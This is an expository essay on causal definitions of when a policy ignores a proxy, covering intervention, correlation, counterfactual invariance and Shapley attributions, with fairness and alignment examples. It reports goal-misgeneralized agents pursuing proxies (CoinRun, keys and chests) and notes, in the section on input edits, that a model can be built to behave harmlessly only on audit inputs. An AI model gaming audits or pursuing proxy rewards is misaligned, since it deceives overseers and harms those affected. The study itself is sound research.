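# When Does a Policy Not Depend on a Proxy? Definitions by Intervention and by Correlation

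## The question, and the causal ideas it needs

A policy is a rule, possibly a random one, that turns what a system observes into what it does. A proxy is a variable that is correlated with another variable that matters, as postcode is with race, or the length of an answer with its quality. People who build or audit automated systems often want a policy to act on the variable that matters and ignore the proxy. There are two main ways to define "ignore". Under definitions by correlation, a policy ignores a proxy if its actions are statistically unrelated to the proxy in the data. Under definitions by intervention, it ignores the proxy if its behaviour stays the same when someone directly changes the proxy.

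The two definitions can disagree even in a small example. A target is behind one of two glass doors, left or right with equal probability, and G is its location. A sign, P, points to the correct door 90% of the time, whichever door that is. The agent's action, A, is the door it walks through. One policy, the target-seeker, sees the target and goes to it, while another, the sign-follower, goes where the sign points. In ordinary runs they pick the same door 90% of the time, so someone who watches ten runs has about a one in three chance of never seeing them differ.

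Most people would say that the follower depends on the sign and the seeker does not, even though the seeker also walks in the direction the sign points in nine runs out of ten.

### Conditioning and intervening

To say what separates the two policies, one has to describe how each run comes about, and not only how often each combination of sign, target and door turns up. The standard tool is the structural causal model, which Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, take over from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Such a model contains the variables of interest, a separate source of random noise for each, and a function for each that fixes its value from its direct causes and its noise. The noise sources are independent of one another, and no variable may be among its own causes, even indirectly. For the doors the model has three lines:

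- G := left or right, by a fair coin
- P := G with probability 0.9, otherwise the other door
- A := G for the seeker, or A := P for the follower

The sign ":=" marks an assignment, not an equation. Tschantz (2022) explains in *What is Proxy Discrimination?* that it works in one direction, so a change to the right-hand side can alter the left-hand side, but not the reverse.

The causal graph has an arrow from each variable to every variable whose function takes it as an input. The seeker's graph has the arrows G → P and G → A, and the follower's has G → P → A. An arrow only marks a possible influence, because a function can ignore one of its inputs. If each policy receives both the view through the glass and the sign, the two policies have the same graph and differ only in the function for A.

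That function is the policy. Everitt and colleagues leave the line for the decision blank, and an agent chooses a policy by filling it in. In tasks with many steps, the policy gives a distribution over actions for each state the agent may be in. A classifier that outputs a label, or a reward model that scores a language model's answer, is a policy with a single step.

Conditioning is a matter of selecting runs. Take all the runs, keep those in which the sign happens to point right, and count how often the seeker goes right in them. The sign points right in half of all runs, and in 45% of all runs it points right with the target on the right, so

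Pr(A = right | P = right) = 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9.

Intervening means changing the model. Delete the line for P, write P := right in its place, and leave the other lines alone. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes the operation as surgery that removes every arrow into P. The usual notation is do(P = right). The coin that places the target is still fair, and the seeker still goes to the target, so

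Pr(A = right | do(P = right)) = 0.5.

The answer is also 0.5 after do(P = left). Somebody could turn the sign all day without changing what the seeker does.

| | Target-seeker | Sign-follower |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the target in ordinary runs | 1 | 0.9 |
| Goes right when the sign happens to point right | 0.9 | 1 |
| Goes right when somebody sets the sign to right | 0.5 | 1 |
| Goes right when somebody sets the sign to left | 0.5 | 0 |

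The gap between 0.9 and 0.5 arises because the target G is a common cause, or confounder, of the sign P and the seeker's action A. A sign that happens to point right is evidence of the target's location, which the seeker acts on, but a sign set by hand is not. Confounding of this kind generally makes the two probabilities differ. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) proves this for a simple case in which two variables both copy a third that equals 1 with probability p. Observing the first copy at 1 makes the second certain to be 1, whereas setting the first copy to 1 leaves the second's probability of being 1 at p, so the two answers differ for every p strictly between 0 and 1. With p at one half, this is the door example with a sign that is always correct.

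Conditioning and intervening agree when one conditions on all of the policy's inputs. Among runs with the target on the right, the seeker goes right whichever way the sign points, whether chance or a person set the sign. An observer who records all the inputs can therefore learn a good deal just by watching, provided that the sign sometimes points away from the target, which never happens with a perfect sign.

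Hernán and Robins (2020) illustrate the same difference in *Causal Inference* with invented medical data. Of 20 people, 13 receive a heart transplant and 7 of those die (54%), while 3 of the 7 who go without die (43%), so transplant and death are associated. But the example also specifies what would have happened to each person with and without a transplant. Ten of the 20 would have died if everyone had received one, and ten if nobody had, so the transplant has no effect on average. It would still have changed the outcome for 12 of the 20, causing death in six cases and preventing it in the other six. So even when effects are defined by intervention, "no effect" can mean no effect on average or no effect on any individual.

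### Two meanings of "proxy"

In writing on fairness, a proxy is a stand-in for a sensitive attribute S, such as race or sex. A lender that deletes race from its data may still have a model that treats applicants differently by race, because a learning algorithm can reconstruct the missing column from the others. Tschantz distinguishes two kinds of claim about proxies. "Zip code is a proxy for race in lending" is a claim that the two variables are associated in a population. To say that a credit model *uses* zip code as a proxy for race is a claim about the model, and it can be false even when the first claim is true, since the model may not use zip code at all. A proxy also doesn't have to be a cause or an effect of what it stands for. In another of Tschantz's examples, an employer wants to avoid staff with expensive healthcare and screens for willingness to gather shopping carts. Good health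 leads to both that willingness and lower healthcare costs, though neither causes the other.

In AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue what their designers intend, a proxy is a stand-in for the intended goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines a proxy goal as a reward function that favours much the same behaviour as the true goal in most training situations but radically different behaviour in some new ones. For example, if the cheese in a maze is usually in the top-left corner, a mouse that goes to the corner will nearly always reach the cheese. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy reward as one that correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that some base policy visits. Average vehicle speed is such a proxy for smooth traffic as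 long as people drive normally, but the correlation can break down once a system optimises speed for its own sake. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses the same definition, which establishes what counts as a proxy but not whether a given policy depends on one.

Strictly, these alignment proxies are goals or rewards, not single variables, but they usually involve a variable, such as the corner's location or the cars' speed, and P can stand for that variable.

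Alignment and fairness differ in whether the variable behind the proxy should influence the policy. In alignment, P stands in for G, which should influence the policy, so relying on P does harm only where P and G diverge. In fairness, P stands in for S, which should not, and relying on P can do harm even when the two match perfectly. For example, a postcode that matched race perfectly would be the worst postcode to use.

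### Responding to a proxy and pursuing it

The sign-follower responds to the sign when it chooses a door, so the arrow runs from P to A. Now suppose that the agent can also turn the sign, and that its goal is to stand at whichever door the sign indicates. It could pick the nearer door and turn the sign to match. The arrow that matters now runs from A to P, and the agent is pursuing the proxy because it acts in order to bring P about. An agent that changes P only as a side effect, such as by bumping the sign as it walks past, is not pursuing it.

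The two worries call for different remedies. Everitt and colleagues illustrate them with a university that predicts applicants' grades and a service that recommends posts. The university does not want its predictor to respond to race or gender. The recommender's designers want it to adapt to each user's interests, but fear it will shift the user's opinions to make clicks easier to predict. The same distinction applies to a shutdown button, since a system should respond to the button but not try to keep anyone from pressing it.

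*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes a trained agent that pursued a proxy in a maze with keys and locked chests. The agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth having. In the test mazes there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent tended to gather all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the surplus keys were useless and collecting them took extra time.

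Interventions can test what an agent pursues as well as what it responds to, but the two tests require changing different things. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) discusses agents in CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps towards a coin that is normally at the far right of the level. If we put the coin directly in front of the agent and the agent still runs to the end of the level, it did not intend to get the coin.

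### Why the word "ignores" needs a definition

A lender tells an auditor that its model ignores race. An engineer adds a penalty during training so that a reward model will ignore the length of an answer. A developer argues that a system is safe because it ignores whether anyone is watching. Each claim needs a test, and different tests can give opposite answers.

An auditor who has only logs of the door task would find that the seeker goes right 90% of the time when the sign points right and 10% of the time when it points left. Measured by the gap between these two rates, the seeker depends heavily on the sign, even though it is the best-behaved policy in the example. Penalizing the gap in training would reward the seeker for sometimes missing the target.

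Auditors who test by intervention can still honestly report contradictory results, because the result depends on whether they hold other inputs fixed when they change one. Tschantz gives two small models that show this. In the first, a score is the sum of two inputs, P and X, and in the population P causes X to take the value −P. Changing P while holding X fixed changes the score. If X is allowed to respond, the score stays at zero, and an analyst with the logs finds no correlation between P and the score either. In the second model, the score is simply X, and X copies P. Changing P while holding X fixed now has no effect, but if X is allowed to respond, P fully determines the score.

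A policy can also perform well while depending on the proxy. The sign-follower reaches the target in 90% of runs, so a training process that stops anywhere within 0.1 of the best attainable reward may stop at the sign-follower. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this result, with total reward scaled between 0 and 1. Suppose the share of training situations in which pursuing the proxy goal can reduce true reward is no larger than the shortfall in reward that training tolerates. Then at least one policy that passes as near-optimal in training will pursue the proxy goal in deployment. The theorem does not show that training will find such a policy.

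### What acting adds to watching

Correlations can be estimated from records alone, but an intervention requires someone to set the variable, and an agent sets at least some variables when it acts. People who visit the doctor are often ill, but sending someone to the doctor does not make them ill, so records of visits mislead about the effect of visiting. Schulte and Poupart (2024) argue in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* that an agent learning from its own experience avoids this error because it has access to the causes of its own actions. No hidden common cause can then link its action to the reward that followed, so the conditional probability of reward, given the action and what the agent observed, is also the causal one.

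The same guarantee doesn't hold for records of someone else's behaviour. For example, a human driver may brake because of the tail light of the car in front, and a system that learns from recordings that omit the tail light will misjudge the effects of braking.

The door example can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a learner studies logs of the target-seeker that show which door it chose and what it found, but not the sign or the view through the glass. Every chosen door had a target behind it. The learner tosses a coin, goes right, and treats its own choice as one more entry in the log. It concludes that the target is certainly on the right, when the true chance is one half. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) calls such errors delusions and traces them to agents that take their own actions as evidence about the task. The remedy is to treat an action, once taken, as an intervention. *Causal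 Machine Learning* (2022) makes the same point with a game of two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog, in which the learner copies an expert who knew where the prize was.

An agent can still learn from passive data how to experiment. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, trained agents purely to imitate an expert who first experimented on a small system of variables and then used the results to reach a goal. In the tests, one variable influenced another that it had never influenced in the training data. The agents found this link and used it to earn close to the best possible reward, but they still had to run the experiments themselves at test time.

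Acting does not protect an agent from proxies either. An agent learns what its actions do, but it may not learn which of two features brought the reward if the two always occur together. The CoinRun agents of Langosco and colleagues learned entirely from their own play, but during training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so they could not learn whether the reward came from getting the coin or reaching the end. When the coin was elsewhere, they mostly ran past it. Placing the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels made this much less common.

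## Invariance under intervention: several definitions that disagree

We can test whether a policy depends on a proxy by setting the proxy by hand and seeing whether behaviour changes. A definition based on this test has to specify whether the policy's other inputs may respond, and whether a change in behaviour means a change in the average action, in how often each action occurs, or in the action taken in a single case. Researchers have made these choices differently.

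To compare the tests, we write the policy as A := m(P, X, R), where X is the inputs other than P and R is the policy's own randomness, such as a coin toss.

### Changing the proxy alone

The narrowest test changes P and keeps everything else fixed. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, call an input influential if changing it alone can change the output for at least one setting of the other inputs. For a policy without randomness, P has no direct effect when

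m(p, x) = m(p′, x) for all p, p′ and x.

A proxy can influence decisions even when the records show no association between those decisions and the attribute it stands for. In one of their examples, a bank offers loans to applicants from mostly white postcodes. To mask the pattern, it also offers loans to people who have shown little interest in borrowing and will probably decline. The offers then have no association with race, but the postcode still influences them.

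Because the condition covers all values, a credit model that uses the postcode only for applicants over 150 fails it, even though no applicant will ever be affected. Tschantz points out a more common problem, which is that some learning algorithms use any feature even slightly associated with the outcome. An auditor may therefore find that every input has an influence, and has to rank these influences by size.

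Tschantz extends the definition to random policies in two ways. The deterministic version treats R as one more input and holds it fixed, so it compares what the policy does with P = p and with P = p′ on the same toss of the coin. The probabilistic version compares how often each action occurs:

Pr(A = a | do(P = p, X = x)) = Pr(A = a | do(P = p′, X = x)).

The probabilistic and deterministic definitions disagree, for example, when A := P xor R, where P is 0 or 1 and R is a fair coin with the same two values. The action A is 1 when exactly one of P and R is 1. This happens half the time whatever the value of P, so the probabilistic test detects no dependence. But on any given toss, changing P changes the action. A clinic has this kind of policy if it assigns two treatments by coin toss and swaps the meaning of heads and tails for patients from one postcode. On the same toss, a patient from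 that postcode would have received the other treatment if they had lived elsewhere, and vice versa, but the odds are the same everywhere. Tschantz suggests that the probabilistic version fits concerns about groups and the deterministic version fits concerns about individuals.

### Letting the other inputs respond

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, set only P and let everything that P influences follow. Under their definition, a policy shows no proxy discrimination if

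Pr(A | do(P = p)) = Pr(A | do(P = p′)) for all p and p′.

This second definition is the absence of a total effect, while the first is the absence of a direct effect. Tschantz's two small models from the previous section show the difference. With A := P + X and X := −P, the two inputs cancel, so P has a direct effect on A but no total effect. With A := X and X := P, P has a total effect but no direct effect, because it affects A only through X. An auditor who prefers the second definition to the first is therefore judging that the cancellation clears the policy in the first model, but that acting through X does not clear it in the second.

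Kilbertus and colleagues also give a cruder criterion, which Tschantz lists as a fourth notion of use alongside the two kinds of influence and the total effect. A policy makes potential use of P if its inputs include P or anything that P influences. We can check this from the causal graph without knowing the function m. Potential use doesn't imply a total effect, since the policy may ignore the input or cancel its effect. But Kilbertus and colleagues prove that P has no total effect on a policy that makes no potential use of it.

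A weaker variant of the total-effect criterion compares only averages:

E[A | do(P = p)] = E[A | do(P = p′)].

Suppose a lender charges everyone in one postcode 5% interest, and in another tosses a coin to charge each borrower either 2% or 8%. Moving a borrower from one postcode to the other leaves the expected rate at 5% but changes the distribution of rates. The lender therefore passes a test that compares averages but fails one that compares whole distributions. When the action is a yes or no, the two tests agree, because the average is the probability of a yes, which determines the whole distribution.

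In another variant, Kilbertus and colleagues say that a policy shows no "individual proxy discrimination" if Pr(A | do(P = p), X = x) is the same for every p. The name is misleading because the condition compares people who have the same X but may differ in everything the policy cannot see, rather than following any one person. Since the action depends only on P, X and the policy's own randomness, the condition amounts to Tschantz's probabilistic test for a direct effect, limited to values of X that can occur.

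### The same action in every single case

To follow one person, a definition needs counterfactuals. Write X(p) for the inputs that a given case would have had if P had been p, with all else left as it was. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, call a predictor f counterfactually invariant to P if

f(X(p)) = f(X(p′)) for all p and p′,

except perhaps in cases whose total probability is zero. If A(p) is the action that the case would have received under P = p, the condition is that A(p) = A(p′). Their motivating examples come from text. A program that rates the sentiment of restaurant reviews should give the same rating after somebody replaces "Mexican" with "Indian" in "tasty Mexican food". (Whether such an edit sets P itself or only what the policy sees is a separate matter, and the next section takes it up.)

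Veitch and colleagues note that counterfactual invariance is stronger than the absence of a total effect because it concerns individual cases as well as frequencies. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, use the xor policy to prove that the difference between the two conditions can be as large as possible. Under this policy, the distribution of actions is the same whether the proxy is set to 0 or 1, but the probability that A(0) equals A(1) is zero. Hernán and Robins's invented transplant data have a milder form of the same pattern.

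A policy can be counterfactually invariant even when a chain of causes runs from P to the action A. In an example adapted from Fawkes and Evans, P adds either 0 or 2 to a whole number X, and the policy depends only on whether X is even. P influences X, and X influences A, but changing P never changes A.

Counterfactual invariance is a strong condition, but nobody can check it directly. A person has only one postcode at a time, so the data contain A(p) or A(p′), never both. Veitch and colleagues therefore work with independences that counterfactual invariance implies and that can be checked in ordinary data, although these do not guarantee it.

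### Along chosen paths only

Sometimes only some of the routes from a variable to the decision are objectionable. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, illustrate this with hiring. In their example, gender affects the decision directly, through an applicant's hobby and through education. They treat education as a legitimate ground for hiring and the hobby as a stand-in for gender. A path-specific effect sends one value of a variable along the chosen paths and another value along all the rest. For a proxy and a set of paths π, it is

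Pr(A = a with p along π and p′ elsewhere) − Pr(A = a | do(P = p′)),

and the policy is invariant along π when this difference is zero for every a, p and p′.

Makhlouf and colleagues compute the effect of gender on hiring along the two objectionable paths, the direct one and the one through the hobby. They use twelve invented applicants and also supply the counterfactual outcomes. If all twelve had been men, the firm would have hired nine. If gender were set to female along those two paths only, and each applicant kept the education he or she would have had as a man, the firm would hire eight. The effect along the two paths is therefore −1/12.

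If π contains only the arrow from P to A, the result is the natural direct effect. Unlike influence as Datta and colleagues define it, this effect is an average over cases. Suppose that A := P xor X, where X is a fair coin that the policy can see and P does not affect. Half the actions are 1 whatever P is, so the natural direct effect is zero. But for either value of X, changing P changes the action, so P is influential.

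Testing the paths one at a time can also miss an effect that needs several of them together. Suppose X := P, and A is 1 when P and X are both 1 and 0 otherwise. If P starts at 0, sending the value 1 along the direct arrow alone leaves X at 0, so A stays at 0. Sending it through X alone also leaves A at 0, because the direct input is still 0. Setting P itself to 1 changes both inputs, so A goes from 0 to 1, the largest effect possible.

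### One example with three answers

The main disagreements also appear in a model with no coins or exact copies. A college ranks applicants by a formula. Let U be an applicant's diligence, which nobody observes, P the amount of practice on old exam papers, and X the exam score. Diligent applicants practise more, and diligence and practice both raise the score:

- P := U + N₁
- X := U + 0.5P + N₂

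U and the two noise terms N₁ and N₂ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The equations are those of Kilbertus and colleagues with specific numbers filled in, except that their common cause is the protected attribute.

The college wants its ranking to ignore practice. Consider the linear policies A = aX + bP. The direct effect of one more unit of practice is b, since X stays fixed. For the total effect, set P to p and put the assignment of X into the formula:

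A = a(U + 0.5p + N₂) + bp = a(U + N₂) + (b + 0.5a)p.

The total effect is therefore b + 0.5a. For the correlation one needs the variance of P, which is 1 + 1 = 2, and the covariance of X with P, which is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. The covariance of A with P is then 2a + 2b. Three policies follow, one for each way of making a quantity zero:

| Policy | Direct effect of P | Total effect of P | Correlation with P |
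|---|---|---|---|
| A = X | 0 | 0.5 | 0.76 |
| A = X − 0.5P | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A = X − P | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |

Each policy meets exactly one of the three conditions, b = 0, b = −0.5a and b = −a. Any two of them together force both weights to zero, so only the policy that treats all applicants alike meets more than one. Invariance along the path through X alone would be a fourth condition. The effect along that path is 0.5a, so a must be zero, and the college would have to drop the exam score and rank by practice.

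The first policy ranks applicants by exam score, so they can improve their rank by practising. The second deducts the marks that practice earned. More practice then doesn't improve an applicant's rank, but applicants who practise a lot still rank higher on average because they are more diligent. The third policy removes this correlation by deducting more marks than practice earns. Each extra unit of practice adds 0.5 to the exam score and 1 to the deduction, so it lowers the adjusted score by 0.5.

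The criteria also reduce accuracy by different amounts. Suppose the college wants to estimate diligence and rescales each policy to minimize its mean squared error. Without any information, the error would be 1. The best unrestricted linear formula is (X + 0.5P)/3, which has an error of 0.33 and fails all three tests. Ranking by score alone gives 0.36, removing the total effect gives 0.50, and removing the correlation gives 0.83. In this model, ignoring P adds little error, while forcing the correlation to zero discards most of the inputs' information about diligence.

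An effect can also coexist with zero correlation in a less artificial-looking system. In a hypothetical example by Makhlouf and colleagues, a school district's program fires 5.8% of teachers whose pupils start the year weak and the same share of those whose pupils start strong. But it fires 25% of the few teachers who have weak classes in rich neighbourhoods. The program would fire 13% of teachers if every class were weak, and about 4.4% if every class were strong. The neighbourhood influences both the pupils' level and the firing decision, and in the records its influence exactly offsets the effect of the pupils' level.

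### Why a policy may have to read the proxy

Only one policy in the table has no total effect of practice, and it takes the amount of practice, P, as an input. A college that left P out of its formula and used only the exam score could not avoid the effect, because practice has already raised the score. Similarly, a shopkeeper who sells cherries in tubs of various weights has to know what each tub weighs to keep the price from depending on it.

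Kilbertus and colleagues turn this into a procedure for removing the total effect. In the college example it goes as follows:

1. Set P to p, and delete the assignment that normally produces it.
2. Replace each input in the policy by its assignment, and repeat until only p and variables without causes in the model remain. This gives the formula above, A = a(U + N₂) + (b + 0.5a)p.
3. Restrict the weights so that p drops out. Here b = −0.5a, so A = a(X − 0.5P).
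4. Fit whatever remains free, here the weight a, to labelled data.

The deduction 0.5P is E[X | do(P)], the average score applicants would have if somebody set their practice to P. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that if each unit of P shifts X by a fixed amount, P has no total effect on any policy that uses only X − E[X | do(P)].

They warn against a similar-looking shortcut, which is to regress X on P in ordinary records and subtract the fitted value, E[X | P]. In the college example the fitted value is P, twice the correct deduction. One more unit of practice raises the score by 0.5 and also indicates that the applicant's diligence is 0.5 higher on average, and the regression adds the two together. The shortcut therefore produces X − P, the policy that punishes practice. The two deductions agree if everything that causes P affects X only through P, as it would here if diligence had no direct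 effect on the score. Otherwise the analyst has to estimate a causal effect, which often requires an instrumental variable, one that shifts P without affecting X in any other way. For example, if the college mailed free exam papers to randomly chosen applicants, whether an applicant received them could serve as the instrument.

Besides a correct causal graph, the procedure needs a policy that can separate P's contribution from the rest, as Kilbertus (2021) explains in his doctoral thesis, *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*. Subtraction works if P enters as an added term, and division works if it enters as a factor that is never zero. But if P enters through an expression such as sin(exp(X₁P)), where X₁ is another input, it is unclear how a policy could neutralise P even if it knows P's value.

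The linear model also assumes that practice helps everyone equally. Suppose instead that a unit of practice adds a full mark for half the applicants and nothing for the rest, regardless of diligence. The average gain is still 0.5, so setting P still doesn't change the average of X − 0.5P. But each additional unit of practice now raises X − 0.5P by 0.5 for half the applicants and lowers it by 0.5 for the rest. The policy is still invariant in expectation but no longer counterfactually invariant. It also fails the test on distributions, because the values of X − 0.5P spread out as P moves away from zero.

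When effects vary from case to case, there may be no useful policy that is counterfactually invariant. Fawkes and Evans prove that in almost all causal models whose variables take finitely many values, a function of the variables other than P is counterfactually invariant only if it uses none that P influences. If P influences all of them, only constant functions remain. A policy that also reads P may still have to be constant. Let P and X both be 0 or 1, and suppose that every combination of X(0) and X(1) occurs in some applicant. Invariance then requires m(0, X(0)) = m(1, X(1)) for all four combinations, so m must be constant.

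Fawkes and Evans also state that a counterfactually invariant variable can have no arrow from P. The policy A = X − 0.5P in the original college model is a counterexample. Its action is U + N₂ whatever the value of P, so it is invariant in every case, but the policy takes P as an input. Their proof does not account for the fact that P may also influence the policy's other inputs, and exact cancellation depends on that influence. Researchers who infer causes from data usually assume that effects do not cancel exactly. Kilbertus and colleagues reply that such cancellation is not strange in a designed policy, since the designer aims for it.

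### Policies that act many times

At each step t, a policy that acts over many steps encounters a proxy Pₜ and takes an action Aₜ, both of which can affect later inputs. This makes "set P" ambiguous. A one-time intervention sets the proxy at a single step and leaves its assignments at other steps unchanged. A sustained intervention sets the proxy at every step, which also removes any influence of the agent's actions on it.

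An agent can pass either test and fail the other. Suppose there is a row of ten rooms, each with a left door, a right door and a sign pointing to one of them. One agent takes the right door whenever the sign differs from the one in the previous room, and otherwise takes the left. It goes left throughout whether somebody turns all ten signs left or all ten right, but turning a single sign changes its route. Another agent goes left until it has seen three right-pointing signs in a row. If the signs normally point left, turning any one of them doesn't change its route, but turning all of them does.

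A stricter sustained test would compare every possible sequence of signs, not only constant ones. If no sequence would change the agent's actions in any single case, then no one-time intervention would either, because the signs that follow the intervention form one of those sequences. This inference fails if the test compares only the distributions of actions. For example, let A := P₁ xor P₂ xor X, where X is a fair coin that the policy sees and P₂ copies X unless an experimenter sets it. If the experimenter sets both proxies, the action is 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever values are chosen. If the experimenter sets only P₁, P₂ still equals X, so the two cancel and the action equals P₁.

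One must also decide whether to hold past actions fixed. Suppose an agent passes through ten rooms, each with a sign. It follows the sign in the first room and then takes the door on the same side in every later room. If an experimenter reverses the first sign, all ten actions change. A second experimenter tests one step at a time, holding the record of past actions fixed. After the first room, this experimenter can reverse every sign seen so far and find no response, because the agent consults only its past actions. The first experimenter will report that one sign determines the entire route, and the second that the signs matter in one room out of ten. Both are correct, since nine of the ten effects run through the agent's own earlier choices.

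Effects can also pass through the agent's surroundings. Suppose an agent never reads signs but avoids crowds, and other visitors to the building do read the signs. Turning the first sign sends those visitors to the right, and when the agent meets them later, it turns left. The sign has no direct effect on the agent's choice at any step, but it has a total effect over the whole walk.

### Which criteria imply which

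For a single decision, the absence of potential use is the strongest guarantee. If neither P nor anything that P influences is among the inputs, the policy passes every test by intervention. Counterfactual invariance implies the absence of a total effect, because if changing P never changes the action, it cannot change how often each action occurs. The absence of a total effect in turn implies invariance in expectation. The xor policy shows that the converse of the first implication fails, and the lender with the random interest rate shows the same for the second. Among the tests for a direct effect, the deterministic version implies the probabilistic one, but the xor policy again shows that the converse fails.

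In general, the absence of a direct effect doesn't imply counterfactual invariance or the absence of a total effect, and neither of those implies the absence of a direct effect. Some of these implications do hold, but only when P influences none of the policy's other inputs. Setting P then doesn't change X, so the deterministic test for a direct effect and counterfactual invariance agree on all inputs that can occur, and passing the probabilistic test rules out a total effect. Even then, a policy can pass the test for a total effect and fail both tests for a direct one, as a policy that outputs P xor a visible coin does.

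Zero correlation with P neither implies nor follows from any of these criteria. For example, the college's third policy has zero correlation but both kinds of effect. The target-seeker in the door example has neither kind of effect, but its choices are still correlated with the sign.

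## Changing the input versus changing the fact in the world

An auditor wants to know whether a lender's model depends on where applicants live. She can change the postcode on an application and run the model again, or she can find out what happens when an applicant moves house. Moving may also change the applicant's rent, commute and home value, which are also inputs to the model. The notation do(P = p) can describe either change, so a claim about its effect must specify which one it means.

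Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, distinguish changing the input from changing the fact by using two variables for each feature, one for the true feature of the person or object and one for the value fed into the algorithm. Let P* be the place where the applicant lives and P the postcode in the file. Normally P := P*. Editing the file replaces that assignment, so P changes while P* and everything else it influences stay the same. Moving house changes P*, which can change both P and the other inputs.

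Editing P alone therefore measures a direct effect, and changing P* measures a total effect. For example, the college in the previous section ranks applicants by exam score X and practice P. Under the policy A = X − 0.5P, an applicant who falsely reports one extra unit of practice loses half a mark. An applicant who actually does the extra practice loses nothing on average, because their exam score rises enough to offset the deduction. Under A = X, a false report has no effect, while real practice earns half a mark.

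### What each test establishes

Changing the input is easy and exact. Janzing and colleagues point out that the only causal knowledge it requires is that an algorithm's inputs cause its output. The auditor doesn't need to know why people live where they do or how rents depend on postcodes. She can run the model on thousands of pairs of files that differ in a single entry, and any difference in output within a pair must come from that entry.

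Changing the postcode entry in a model's input shows whether the model uses that entry. A lender that has deleted the postcode column passes this test automatically, even if its model infers the postcode from the rent and the commute.

Changing the fact would reveal that route, but it is much harder. The auditor needs either a causal model of how rent and commute respond to a move, or an experiment. The college could run an experiment by mailing free exam papers to randomly chosen applicants, but few lenders can assign people to neighbourhoods. The result also depends on the record-keeping as well as the model. If the lender's file still contains the old address and rent, moving house does not change the model's output, however heavily the model relies on the postcode.

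Changing the input and changing the fact are easy to confuse in the restaurant reviews from the previous section. Replacing "Mexican" with "Indian" in a review changes the text but not the restaurant. If the restaurant had really been Indian, the reviewer would have ordered other dishes and might have written a different review. Counterfactual invariance concerns the review that would have been written in that case, and swapping one word produces that review only if the cuisine affects nothing else in the text. For example, if the original review praises the tacos, the edited review will too, although an Indian restaurant would be unlikely to serve them.

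### Combinations that never occur

The main objection to input edits is that they can create odd combinations of this kind. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes a model with three inputs, where X₃ always equals X₁X₂. Changing X₃ alone creates an input that breaks this rule. The training data contained no such inputs, so the model's response to one may have little to do with what it learned from real cases.

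A small family of policies shows how arbitrary the response can be:

A = X₁ + c(X₃ − X₁X₂).

In every real case the bracket is zero, so all these policies take the same actions whatever the value of c, and training on real cases gives no reason to prefer one value to another. If an auditor raises X₃ by one unit and leaves the other inputs alone, the action changes by c. Depending on c, she could report no dependence on X₃ or a very large one, even though the policies make the same real decisions. Kumar and colleagues also note that a developer can exploit this by building a model that discriminates in real cases but behaves harmlessly on the artificial cases that a testing tool generates.

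Still, a combination missing from the data may be possible. Researchers found out what the CoinRun agents had learned by putting the coin where it had never been in training. A sign that has always pointed to the correct door may break tomorrow. The auditor should worry about unfamiliar inputs like these because the policy may receive them in use. The product X₃, by contrast, will equal X₁X₂ as long as the software computes it correctly. So before giving weight to the policy's response to an edited input, the auditor has to judge whether that input could ever reach the policy.

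### The dispute over Shapley values

Researchers have debated these issues most thoroughly in work on explaining individual predictions. Suppose a model f gives an applicant a score above the average. A Shapley value is the share of that difference credited to one input. The idea comes from game theory, where Shapley values divide a joint payoff among players according to what each contributes.

To compute it, start with no inputs known, so that the best guess of the score is its average. Then reveal the applicant's inputs one at a time, and record how far each one moves the guess. The amount depends on the order, so average it over all orders. If v(S) is the guess when the inputs in the set S are known, then with two inputs the credit to the second is

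φ₂ = ½[v({2}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1, 2}) − v({1})].

The credits always add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average. The disagreement is about v(S), because the model can't run with inputs missing, and somebody has to decide how to fill them in. There are two main options:

- **Conditional:** draw the missing inputs from cases that match the known ones, so that v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].
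- **Interventional:** fix the known inputs and draw the missing ones from the whole population, whatever the known ones are.

The second amounts to editing the inputs. Janzing and colleagues show that it gives the expected output after do(X_S = x_S), where the intervention changes the algorithm's inputs but not the facts they describe.

Suppose the model f = X₁ has a second input, X₂, that it never uses. Both inputs are standardised and jointly normal, with a correlation of 0.8. One case has X₁ = x₁ and X₂ = 1. The average of X₁ is 0.8 among cases with X₂ = 1, compared with 0 in the whole population.

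| | Conditional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| Guess with nothing known | 0 | 0 |
| Guess with only X₂ known | 0.8 | 0 |
| Guess with only X₁ known | x₁ | x₁ |
| Guess with both known | x₁ | x₁ |
| Credit to X₂ | 0.4 | 0 |
| Credit to X₁ | x₁ − 0.4 | x₁ |

The conditional version assigns the unused input ½ × 0.8 = 0.4. It does so even when x₁ = 0 and the prediction is exactly average, in which case X₁ receives −0.4 so that the two attributions sum to zero.

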